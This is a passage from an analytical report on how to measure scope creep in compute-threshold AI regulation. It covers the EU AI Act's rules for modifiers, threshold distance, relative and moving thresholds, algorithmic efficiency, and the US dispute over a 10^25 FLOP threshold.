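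The forecasts are also cumulative, so they never go down. They still count the models of a company that stopped training years ago, even if it has withdrawn them all. Kumar and Manning give other reasons why their totals may exceed the number of regulated models. Some models are available only in countries where the rule does not apply, image and video generators may not count as general-purpose, and developers may avoid releasing a model where doing so would bring new duties. Leaving out the three video models on Epoch AI's list would reduce the model count to 30 but would not remove any companies, because OpenAI and Google made all three and have other models on the list.

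Small errors in compute estimates change the number of developers covered by a larger percentage than the number of models. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are on the list only because of models that Epoch AI puts between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If those estimates were slightly too high, the number of models would fall from 33 to 29 (12%) and the number of developers from 12 to 9 (25%). Critics of scope creep also worry most about developers just above a threshold. An evaluator with limited time should check the compute estimates for these developers before those for OpenAI's eight models.

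### Companies that modify another developer's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and limits their documentation to the changes and the new training data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the new model counts as one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

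Because the test is relative, the amount of compute that triggers it varies greatly. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would have to use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Aramco or Inflection used to train an entire model. For a small model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the original compute is only 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A company with 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that in a little over a week at full speed, or a few weeks at realistic speeds. The first modifiers to become providers may therefore be fairly small companies working on small models, which would change the type of covered entity as well as the number.

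A modifier often does not know how much compute the original developer used. If the modifier cannot estimate the amount, the guidelines substitute the relevant legal threshold. The modifier then becomes a provider once its modification uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

It is unclear whether the compute used in successive modifications should be added together. Suppose a company starts from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and modifies it four times, using 10^23 FLOP each time. Each modification uses 10% of the original compute, and together they use 40%. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not address this case, although the Act's emphasis on a model's whole life cycle and on cumulative compute is relevant to it. Until the Commission or a court decides, an evaluator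 should count providers both ways. If the Commission later announced that modifications are cumulative, some companies would become providers without having trained anything new.

The Commission wrote in the guidelines that few modifications met the test then and that the number could rise as modifiers use more compute. That expectation belongs in the baseline, and a moderate rise in the number of modifiers would fit it.

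### Separating growth from rule change

Once the evaluator has comparable counts for two dates, they should apply the original rule to the current population to see how much of the difference comes from changes in the industry and how much from changes in the rule. Suppose a rule covered 8 firms when it was adopted. Years later, an amended version covers 45, and the original version would have covered 30.

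Growth = 30 − 8 = 22

Rule change = 45 − 30 = 15

Of the 37 additional firms, 22 would have been covered without any change to the rule, and 15 are covered only because the rule changed. For those 15, the evaluator looks for the decision that brought them in and asks whether it was made openly. For the other 22, there may have been no decision, and the evaluator has to ask whether they fall within the rule's purpose.

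"Rule" here has to include guidance and counting methods as well as the statute. If an agency starts counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, some developers will cross the threshold even though it has not moved, and they belong among the 15.

The result depends on the order of the steps. The evaluator could instead apply the new rule to the original population. If the amended rule would have covered 14 firms at the start, the amendment accounts for only 6 of the additional firms (14 − 8) and growth for 31 (45 − 14). The two results differ by 9 firms, which are covered only because the industry grew and the rule widened. Applying the old rule first is the better default because it shows how many firms would have been covered without the amendment. But an agency that wanted to play down its amendment could choose the other order, so a careful report would give both results.

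Totals also don't show how many firms entered and left. If 3 of the original 8 firms closed, a net increase of 22 means that 25 new firms entered through growth. An evaluator should therefore keep lists of firm names and compare them. Recalculating the first count with current data also helps, because databases fill in slowly. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data behind their forecast for this reason. If 2 more firms turn out to have been above the threshold at the start, the first count rises from 8 to 10 and the net increase falls from 22 to 20.

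The EU's test for modifiers shows that a change to a rule can have a large effect on the number of covered entities later even if it has none at first. In April 2025 the Commission proposed a fixed cutoff for ordinary general-purpose models, at a third of the proposed 10^22 FLOP threshold, or about 3 × 10^21. A company that spent 10^22 FLOP modifying a model trained with 10^24 would have become a provider under the draft but does not under the final guidelines, because it used only 1% of the original compute. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu reported that no publicly available model met even the draft test at the time, so the change did not affect the count then. An evaluator who finds that an amendment has had no effect on the count should repeat the calculation a year or two later.

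When a rule becomes narrower, the firms that drop out stop reporting, and the regulator loses the data needed to apply the old rule. The evaluator then has to rely on outside databases or on a final report that the regulator collected before the change.

### What kinds of firms

The number of covered entities doesn't by itself show whether a rule's scope has crept. If a rule goes from covering 8 entities to covering 30, the new ones might be large companies training models close to the frontier, or they might be mostly universities and start-ups whose models would have been impressive five years earlier. These cases deserve opposite verdicts, so the evaluator needs at least six facts about each covered entity.

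| Characteristic | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | Annual revenue, with affiliates, above or below $500 million and in smaller bands below that | The state laws use $500 million to separate large developers from the rest |
| Staff | Total employees | A firm of 15 people is unlikely to have a compliance team |
| Status | Company, university, non-profit or public body | Supporters of compute thresholds promised to spare academic researchers |
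| Open-weight release | Whether others can download the model, and on what licence | The EU exempts some open-source providers from part of their duties, and others can modify the model |
| Distance from the frontier | Compute of the firm's largest model as a share of the largest known run | It shows whether the firm resembles those the rule was written for |
| Training activity | Trains from scratch, modifies, or only hosts models | It shows whether the rule has spread to new activities |

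No single characteristic is enough to classify the covered entities. Aramco has enormous revenue, but its model used about 2% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3. A revenue test would group it with the largest AI developers, although it is near the bottom of the list by training compute. The same test would group a new laboratory that has little revenue but a very capable model with minor developers. Cross-tabulating revenue with distance from the frontier shows both cases, and the evaluator should examine most closely the cell for firms that are both small and far behind.

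### What entity-based regulation would change

Some critics would base coverage on characteristics of the company instead of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose such a rule in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample text, which uses an illustrative threshold, covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States produce frontier systems.

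They first argue that training compute is hard to define. They ask whether a failed training run should count, and what would happen to the definition if models kept learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another with the same compute threshold. They also note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding, although o3-mini probably used well under 10^26 FLOP. Some dangers, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets, have little to do with any particular model.

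A threshold based on a company's spending would simplify an evaluator's work in one respect, because nobody would need to decide when a modified model is a new one. The list of covered entities would also include very few universities or start-ups, but it would still grow. A company that tripled its spending every year, roughly the growth rate of investment in the largest training runs, would go from $100 million to $1 billion in a little over two years. Training compute has grown about 4.6 times a year, so a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. A fixed dollar threshold would thus go out of date more slowly than a fixed compute threshold, but legislators would still have to revise it.

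Corporate groups would matter much more than they do now, because a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. That seems right for the largest developers, but less certain for a company slightly above the threshold, whose spending on "covered" research may depend on accounting judgement.

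The more serious objection, which they raise, is under-inclusion. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers who matter. They reply that the frontier would still need its own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. A stable list of eight firms would look like a success on this indicator even as such capabilities spread, so the evaluator has to report the under-inclusion rate alongside the count.

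Mixed designs like the state laws are also possible, and Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a model-based trigger with company-wide duties as a reasonable intermediate step. If a legislature later replaced the compute test with a spending test, the same decomposition would apply. For example, if the old rule would cover 30 firms and the new one covers 9, of which 8 were among the 30, coverage falls by 21 firms on net. But 22 firms have left and one has entered, and the one that entered may have a legitimate complaint.

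### Where the numbers come from

Notifications to a regulator are the best source of data on the EU's upper tier. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. Some notifications will therefore concern models still in training that may never reach the market. Others will come with a rebuttal, and if the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the category. An evaluator should separately count notifications, accepted rebuttals and models that remain in the category.

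The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The evaluator still has to group the listed models by company, and the list excludes the many providers in the lower tier.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these duties, has had to work out whom to contact for the lower tier. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models. The list of recipients would help an evaluator who had access to it, but it shows which providers the office believes are covered, and the law may cover a different set. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for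 downstream providers, which could reveal companies that never came forward.

In California, an evaluator can build a list from the reports that developers publish with their new frontier models. A developer that wrongly believes it is below the threshold will publish nothing and be missing from that list.

Evaluators can find some of these companies in public databases, which do not rely on companies to admit that they are covered. Epoch AI searched new releases, benchmark leaderboards (including Chinese ones), and the most-downloaded large models on the repository Hugging Face. It exhaustively reviewed seven developers with large amounts of hardware and reviewed others only briefly. This method cannot find a model that a company trained but never made public, even though California's definition covers a developer from the start of training. It is also weak for video models, which have no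 standard benchmarks. Epoch AI does not list fine-tuned versions separately, so its count would miss most modifiers.

Comparing two incomplete lists of covered companies gives some idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose a regulator's register has 20 companies, a public database has 15, and 10 appear on both. The database contains half of the register's companies. If it also contains half of all covered companies, there are 30 in total, 5 more than the 25 the two lists name between them. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes that companies on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. But famous developers will be on both, so the true number is probably above 30, and most of the missing companies will be small or obscure.

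## The distance between the threshold and the largest training runs

A fixed compute threshold covers models further and further behind the frontier as developers train larger ones. Threshold distance measures this gap in factors of ten:

D = log10(largest run / threshold)

If the largest training run is exactly at the threshold, D is 0. If it is ten times larger, D is 1, and the rule covers models trained with as little as a tenth of that run's compute. D is negative when legislators set the threshold above the compute used in any training run so far.

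A logarithm suits this purpose because training runs grow by multiplication. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year and the threshold stays where it is, then after t years

D(t) = D(0) + t × log10(g)

so D rises by the same amount every year. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the largest run is 2 × 10^25, and the largest run grows fourfold a year. D starts at log10(2), or about 0.3, and rises by log10(4), or about 0.6, each year. After three years it is about 2.1, which means that the largest run is 128 times the threshold.

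Dividing D by its yearly increase gives roughly how long ago the largest training run was the size of the threshold. In the example, this is 2.1/0.6, or 3.5 years.

### The largest run and its growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's overview of its main findings gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, D rises by 0.70 a year, and the largest run in the example would be 250 times the threshold after three years. Across the interval, it would be 128 to 432 times the threshold.

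The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. D is therefore 1.7 for the EU's 10^25 threshold and 0.7 for the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. As a check, if D grows by 0.70 a year, the largest run should have passed 10^25 FLOP 2.4 years before xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, which is early 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in March of that year.

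The Grok 4 figure rests on Epoch AI's estimate that training took 246 million H100 chip-hours, which is based on what it knew about Grok-3's training and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. D is not very sensitive to errors in this estimate, because doubling or halving it changes D by only 0.3. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2, and even an error that large would change D by 0.34, or about six months of growth.

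The growth rate is a bigger problem. Epoch AI measures it across the top five models, but the compute used in the single largest run grows much less smoothly. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest known run grew 24-fold in 28 months, or about 3.9 times a year. After that, growth of fivefold a year would have brought the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. No run of that size is publicly known. If Grok 4 is still the largest, growth since GPT-4 has averaged only about 2.3 times a year.

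The slowdown appears to be partly real. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it could get better results more cheaply from later stages of training. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and the company also needed chips for experiments and serving customers. Transformer doubted a claim that xAI had already completed such a run, and quoted an Epoch AI analyst who did not expect one until 2027.

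Secrecy probably explains some of it too. Developers usually keep their training compute confidential, and outside estimates can change quickly. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP, so some may have taken more. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir_Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that Anthropic's next large run, planned for January, might take 1.5 × 10^27. The earlier guess for a 2027 frontier model was 6 × 10^27, partly because it was based on a less precise number format in which chips perform more operations. These are one person's guesses, but if the January figure is right, D will be about 1.2 for the state laws and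 2.2 for the EU threshold once that run is finished.

Growth could also slow because training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that developers have been lengthening their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and D would rise by 0.55 a year instead of 0.70. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

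An evaluator should therefore calculate D from the runs known at each date, and use the growth rate only for projections. The table gives D for three rules, calculated this way from Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI made some of its estimates for the earlier models years after the rules were adopted.

| Rule | Threshold | Largest known run at adoption | D at adoption | D in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
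| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | −0.7 | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (June 2024) | 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| California, SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The executive order's threshold stayed above the largest known training runs for as long as the order was in force. Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26, came out the month after the order was revoked. The largest training runs already exceeded the EU threshold when it was adopted, and the gap has since grown by another factor of ten, nearly all of it with the release of Grok-3. Public evidence shows no change in the gap for California's threshold, but that evidence is thin enough that a real increase of about 0.3 could easily have gone unnoticed.

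### The threshold's rank and the share of models near the frontier

Since a single release can change D substantially, an evaluator also needs measures that use more of the data. One is the threshold's rank by training compute among models released over the past year. If the threshold ranked third at adoption and ranks fortieth now, a rule that once covered only the leading models now also covers models from the middle of the industry.

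The Epoch AI list from mid-2025 can serve as an illustration, although it includes older models. Two models were above 10^26 FLOP, so that threshold would have ranked third. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would have ranked 34th, or 56th if the 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out were also above it. Doubling the estimate for Grok-3 would leave both ranks unchanged, because errors affect a threshold's rank only for models close to it. Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If the true figure is below 10^26, the 10^26 threshold would have ranked second.

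Another measure is the share of newly covered models whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run. A high share means the rule is still adding developers who resemble those it was written for. When D is 1 or less, every covered model is within a factor of ten of the largest run, so the share is always 100%. The measure is therefore not yet informative for California, and it became informative for the EU only when Grok-3 appeared.

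The share of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run also depends heavily on a single model. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and six of those 25 (24%) are within a factor of ten of Grok-3. Without Grok-3, the largest model is Claude Opus 4, and 18 of the remaining 24 (75%) are within a factor of ten of it. To reduce this dependence, the evaluator can compare each model with the largest run at the time of its release, so that later, larger runs do not change its classification. The evaluator can also repeat the calculation with the third-largest run as the reference.

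If thresholds stay fixed, the share of covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run should fall over the next few years. In the median scenario of the Epoch AI projections, about 155 notable models cross 10^26 FLOP between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030. Only about 20 of the models released in those two years would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, so roughly seven in eight of the newly covered models would be further behind.

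### A cash threshold that inflation lowered

A similar drift has occurred over decades in American banking law. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Treasury set that figure in 1972, when it was nearly a year's income for the median American family, and had not changed it by 2023.

The consumer price index averaged 41.8 in 1972 and 304.7 in 2023, so prices rose 7.3-fold. A threshold with the same buying power would have been about $73,000 in 2023, while the actual threshold was worth only about $1,370 in 1972 money. Banks therefore had to report many transactions that would have been too small to report in 1972, although nobody had amended the dollar figure.

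By the same formula, the cash threshold drifted by 0.86 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 7.3) in 51 years. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a compute threshold drifts that far in about 15 months. Legislators used to thresholds that take a generation to go out of date may badly underestimate how soon they will need to revisit a compute threshold.

The comparison with the cash rule is imperfect. Inflation made a $10,000 transaction less significant, so the rule became stricter than its purpose required. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP does not become less dangerous because someone else has trained a larger model, and better algorithms may make it more dangerous. A large D is therefore evidence that the threshold has drifted away from the frontier, which is scope creep only if the rule's purpose was to cover the frontier.

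United States merger law, by contrast, ties its threshold to gross national product. Companies must notify the government before large mergers, and in 2000 Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million. The Federal Trade Commission has adjusted it every year since 2005, and it reached $126.4 million in 2025. Companies can look up the new figure before it takes effect, and no company is large enough to move gross national product by itself. An evaluator would not count the yearly increases as departures from the baseline, because Congress wrote the formula into the law.

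### Thresholds relative to the largest run

The simplest way to adjust a compute threshold is to define it as a fraction of the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run, which holds D at 1. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The forecast is stable because it is based on the assumption that the distribution of compute among models, relative to the largest, stays roughly the same. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year, the range between a fixed threshold and that run widens by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, while the range under a relative threshold stays constant.

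The number of models covered is much less certain than the trend. Epoch AI counted a historical median of 3 notable models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. Its median projection for 2030 is 11, with 3 and 56 as plausible extremes. Its count leaves out less notable models. Kumar and Manning fix the threshold at the start of each period, so it is out of date for models released late in the period, which probably raises their figure. A legislature that chose a relative threshold expecting it to cover about 15 models could end up with a quarter as many or four times as many.

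A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP today, taking Grok 4 as the largest. That is five times the EU threshold but half of California's, so adopting it in California would at first widen the rule's coverage.

One drawback is that developers may not know in advance whether they will be covered. Suppose a company starts a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, expects to be covered, and hires staff to write the required reports. Before the run finishes, a rival trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, which raises the threshold to 10^26, and the company no longer has any duties. The preparation was wasted, but the error is in the company's favour. Errors can also go against developers, because the estimated size of the largest run can be revised down even though the largest run to date can never shrink. If new evidence cut the figure for Grok 4 from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26,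 the threshold would fall from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25, and developers with runs between the old and new thresholds would find that they had been covered all along.

A regulator could avoid most of this by publishing the threshold each January and applying it to all runs that begin that year, as the Federal Trade Commission does for mergers. The threshold would still lag behind the largest runs during the year. At fivefold annual growth, a D of 1 in January would rise to 1.7 by the end of December.

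Secret runs are harder to deal with. If the legal definition includes them, one company can move the threshold for everyone else, and the others can't check the number. If it includes only public runs, the threshold will be too low whenever the developer of the largest run doesn't disclose it. Companies could also exploit the rule by exaggerating the size of their runs. If a regulator had accepted the dubious claim of a 10^27 run at xAI, the threshold would have been 10^26, which would have excluded GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25. Using the median of the five largest runs would make the threshold much harder to manipulate, provided the regulator had confidential figures from all five developers and could verify them.

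The most serious drawback is that a dangerous model can drop out of the rule because larger ones appear. If tests show that a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it can still do so after a rival finishes a run of 10^27 FLOP. The legislature could keep models covered once they qualify, but that would not cover an equally capable model that a start-up trains a year later, when the threshold is higher. If the rule was meant to cover every model with a dangerous ability, this would defeat its purpose, and an evaluator could not detect the failure from the number of covered models, which would stay at 15 a year.

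### Proposals for a moving legal definition

Lawmakers have several ways to move a threshold without tying it to the largest training run. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators update thresholds as technology and markets change, and the laws passed since then differ in who can make those updates. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Act also already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

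The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the most direct proposal in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026). It argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to capture a couple of hundred. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would copy the same 10^26 threshold into federal law. The think tank would instead have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to develop and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk.

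Defining coverage by capability tests would keep a dangerous model covered when larger models arrive, because its capabilities would not disappear. But developers would lose a test they can apply before training, and a federal agency would have much more discretion over who is covered. An evaluator would need to know the tests and qualifying scores the agency used each year, then run the old tests on new models to see whether more models were covered because models had improved or because the criteria had become easier to meet.

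New York briefly had a simpler moving threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the original RAISE Act added a minimum compute cost of $100 million to the test of 10^26 operations, and the March 2026 amendments removed it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, so a run of 10^26 operations at the same price per operation would cost about $98 million, just under the minimum. As chips improved, $100 million would have bought more compute, raising the effective threshold. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to the Epoch AI dashboard. If training compute per dollar grew at the same rate, D would have grown by about 0.53 a year instead of 0.70. The cost test would have slowed the drift without requiring an agency to decide anything.

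Other writers would raise the threshold only when the evidence allows. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests setting it just above the current generation of models, testing the next generation for dangerous capabilities, and raising it again if the tests find none. It argues that a threshold raised slowly in this way would impose duties on only a handful of the largest developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a similar proposal for voluntary limits on development from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

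Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should eventually rise or fall. The answer depends on whether a rule is meant to follow the frontier or to cover every dangerous model.

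## When training compute no longer marks the most capable models

Threshold distance compares a rule's compute threshold with the compute used in the largest training run, so it describes the frontier well only while the largest runs produce the most capable models. That link has weakened as developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in all three state laws.

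### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises when developers find better model designs, data or training methods. If it improves by a factor of e each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / e^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the best current estimate of e, about six. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, in two years.

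Measuring e is difficult because benchmarks wear out. Within a few years, and sometimes months, the best models get nearly everything right and testers move on, so models from different years have often taken different tests. Ho and colleagues get around this by giving each model a capability k and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(k − d)))

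A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, just as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. Ho and colleagues build this scale without assuming anything about how capability depends on training compute, so they can then use it to compare how much compute models of different dates needed for the same capability without circular reasoning.

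The estimate is less certain than the formula makes it look. It relies on outside estimates of training compute, and it describes general performance on benchmarks, while the compute needed for the ability that worries a legislator might fall faster or more slowly. If e were three instead of six, the capability in the example would still need 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and a threshold of 10^25 would catch it instead of missing it.

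Even so, the direction is clear, and it means that rules with different purposes need opposite adjustments. Suppose two legislatures both adopt a threshold of 10^26 today. One wants to cover every model as capable as those now trained with that much compute. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, its threshold should fall by 0.78 orders of magnitude a year. The other wants to cover only the largest runs, so its threshold should rise by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year if those runs keep growing fivefold. After two years the first threshold should be 2.8 × 10^24 and the second 2.5 × 10^27, which is 900 times higher. Threshold distance can measure how far out of date the second legislature's rule is, but it has the wrong sign for the first, because a growing distance looks like a reason to raise a threshold that should come down.

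### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also made the claim about most Claude models that day. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

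The word "most" is weak evidence by itself, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. The part about frontier-advancing models matters more. Suppose the most capable model in the world took 8 × 10^25 FLOP while Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, remained the largest known run. Measured from Grok 4, California's threshold distance would be 0.7, and the threshold would seem somewhat behind the frontier. Measured from the most capable model, the distance would be −0.1, because that model would fall below the threshold.

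The statement does not identify the models below the line or specify how far below it they were, and 9 × 10^25 would have very different implications from 10^25. It also leaves unclear whether Anthropic, like California, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when it counts compute. Kaplan also published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, but converting that curve into compute would require knowing how efficient each model's training was.

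The disclosure does not mean that Anthropic falls outside SB 53, since a single run above 10^26 brings a company under the law. But the duty to publish a report applies only to new frontier models, which excludes any model under 10^26, however capable. Anthropic might publish a report voluntarily. An evaluator who counted only companies would record Anthropic as covered and miss the excluded model, so the under-inclusion rate (the share of what the rule was meant to cover that it misses) should be measured for models as well.

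If recent, capable models used less compute than the public figures indicate, they were more efficient than they looked, and e may be higher than the estimate of six. Kaplan's statement is too general to determine how much higher.

### The dispute over 10^25

In the United States, the debate over where to set the threshold has mostly been about 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic (2026) proposed that figure in June in a policy paper, the *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposed rules would cover a developer only if it develops models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

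In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation, Sacks said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models and that smaller companies would find the costs harder to absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

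Supporters of stricter rules criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of these complaints concerns the compute threshold, which suggests that the bill's strictness depends on its other provisions.

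Whether the bill would reach startups depends mainly on the size test, and the evidence that the draft contains one is indirect. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", referring to the June framework. His statement is quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The size test is central to the framework's scope, so it probably carried over. But Cimino also said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law, and a drafter can easily change an "and" to an "or" in the definition of a covered developer, so that definition is the first thing to check in any later version.

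The table applies three tests to five hypothetical developers. SB 53 covers the third because its basic duties have no revenue floor.

| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | AI revenue; AI research spending | 10^25 alone | Anthropic's June test | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million; $80 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large laboratory with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion; $4 billion | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
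| Small laboratory with one huge run | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million; $600 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| New laboratory with rich investors | 5 × 10^25 | None; $1.5 billion | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Oil company with an AI team | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million; $200 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

With the size test, a lower compute threshold need not add duties for small companies. If the bill also replaced SB 53, the small laboratory in the third row would go from some duties to none.

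#### Are leading runs 100 times larger?

Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP is higher than any publicly known run. Grok 4 used 50 times the proposed threshold of 10^25, which is half of Sacks's figure, although a secret or unfinished run could be larger. The bigger problem is that Sacks treats the largest runs as the frontier. If some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP, they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, and a 10^26 threshold would have missed them.

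This evidence comes from Anthropic, which proposed the threshold, and it appeared four days after Sacks's criticism. Nobody outside the company can check it against individual models. Still, it would be odd for Anthropic to understate its compute to regulators and investors to support this argument, and the claim fits what is known about efficiency.

#### Would it "eventually" sweep in startups?

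On compute alone, Sacks has a point. At the price per operation implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $9.8 million. If compute per dollar grows by 49% a year, in line with recent chips, that cost would fall in about six years to below $1 million, which many startups could afford.

"Most of Silicon Valley" will still be an exaggeration for the next few years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implied about 60 developers above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2028, if each kept training as many large models as in 2025. That would be a big increase from 12, but the San Francisco Bay Area has thousands of technology companies.

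The size test affects which companies would be newly covered. A startup with $20 million in AI revenue that tripled every year would need three years to pass $500 million, and few people would call it a startup by then. Inflation alone would not push companies over the revenue threshold, because the framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation. It does not adjust the $1 billion threshold for research spending, which would slowly become easier to reach.

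A version of Sacks's worry applies even with the size test. Once a 10^25 run costs $1 million, any big software company can afford one, so the compute condition no longer excludes companies of that size. The rule would in effect cover every company with $500 million in AI revenue that trains its own model, even if the model only sorts invoices. Some of those companies would be nowhere near the frontier, and covering them could be scope creep. But they would be large companies, so this concern is different from the one about startups.

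#### Does the test cover only the largest developers?

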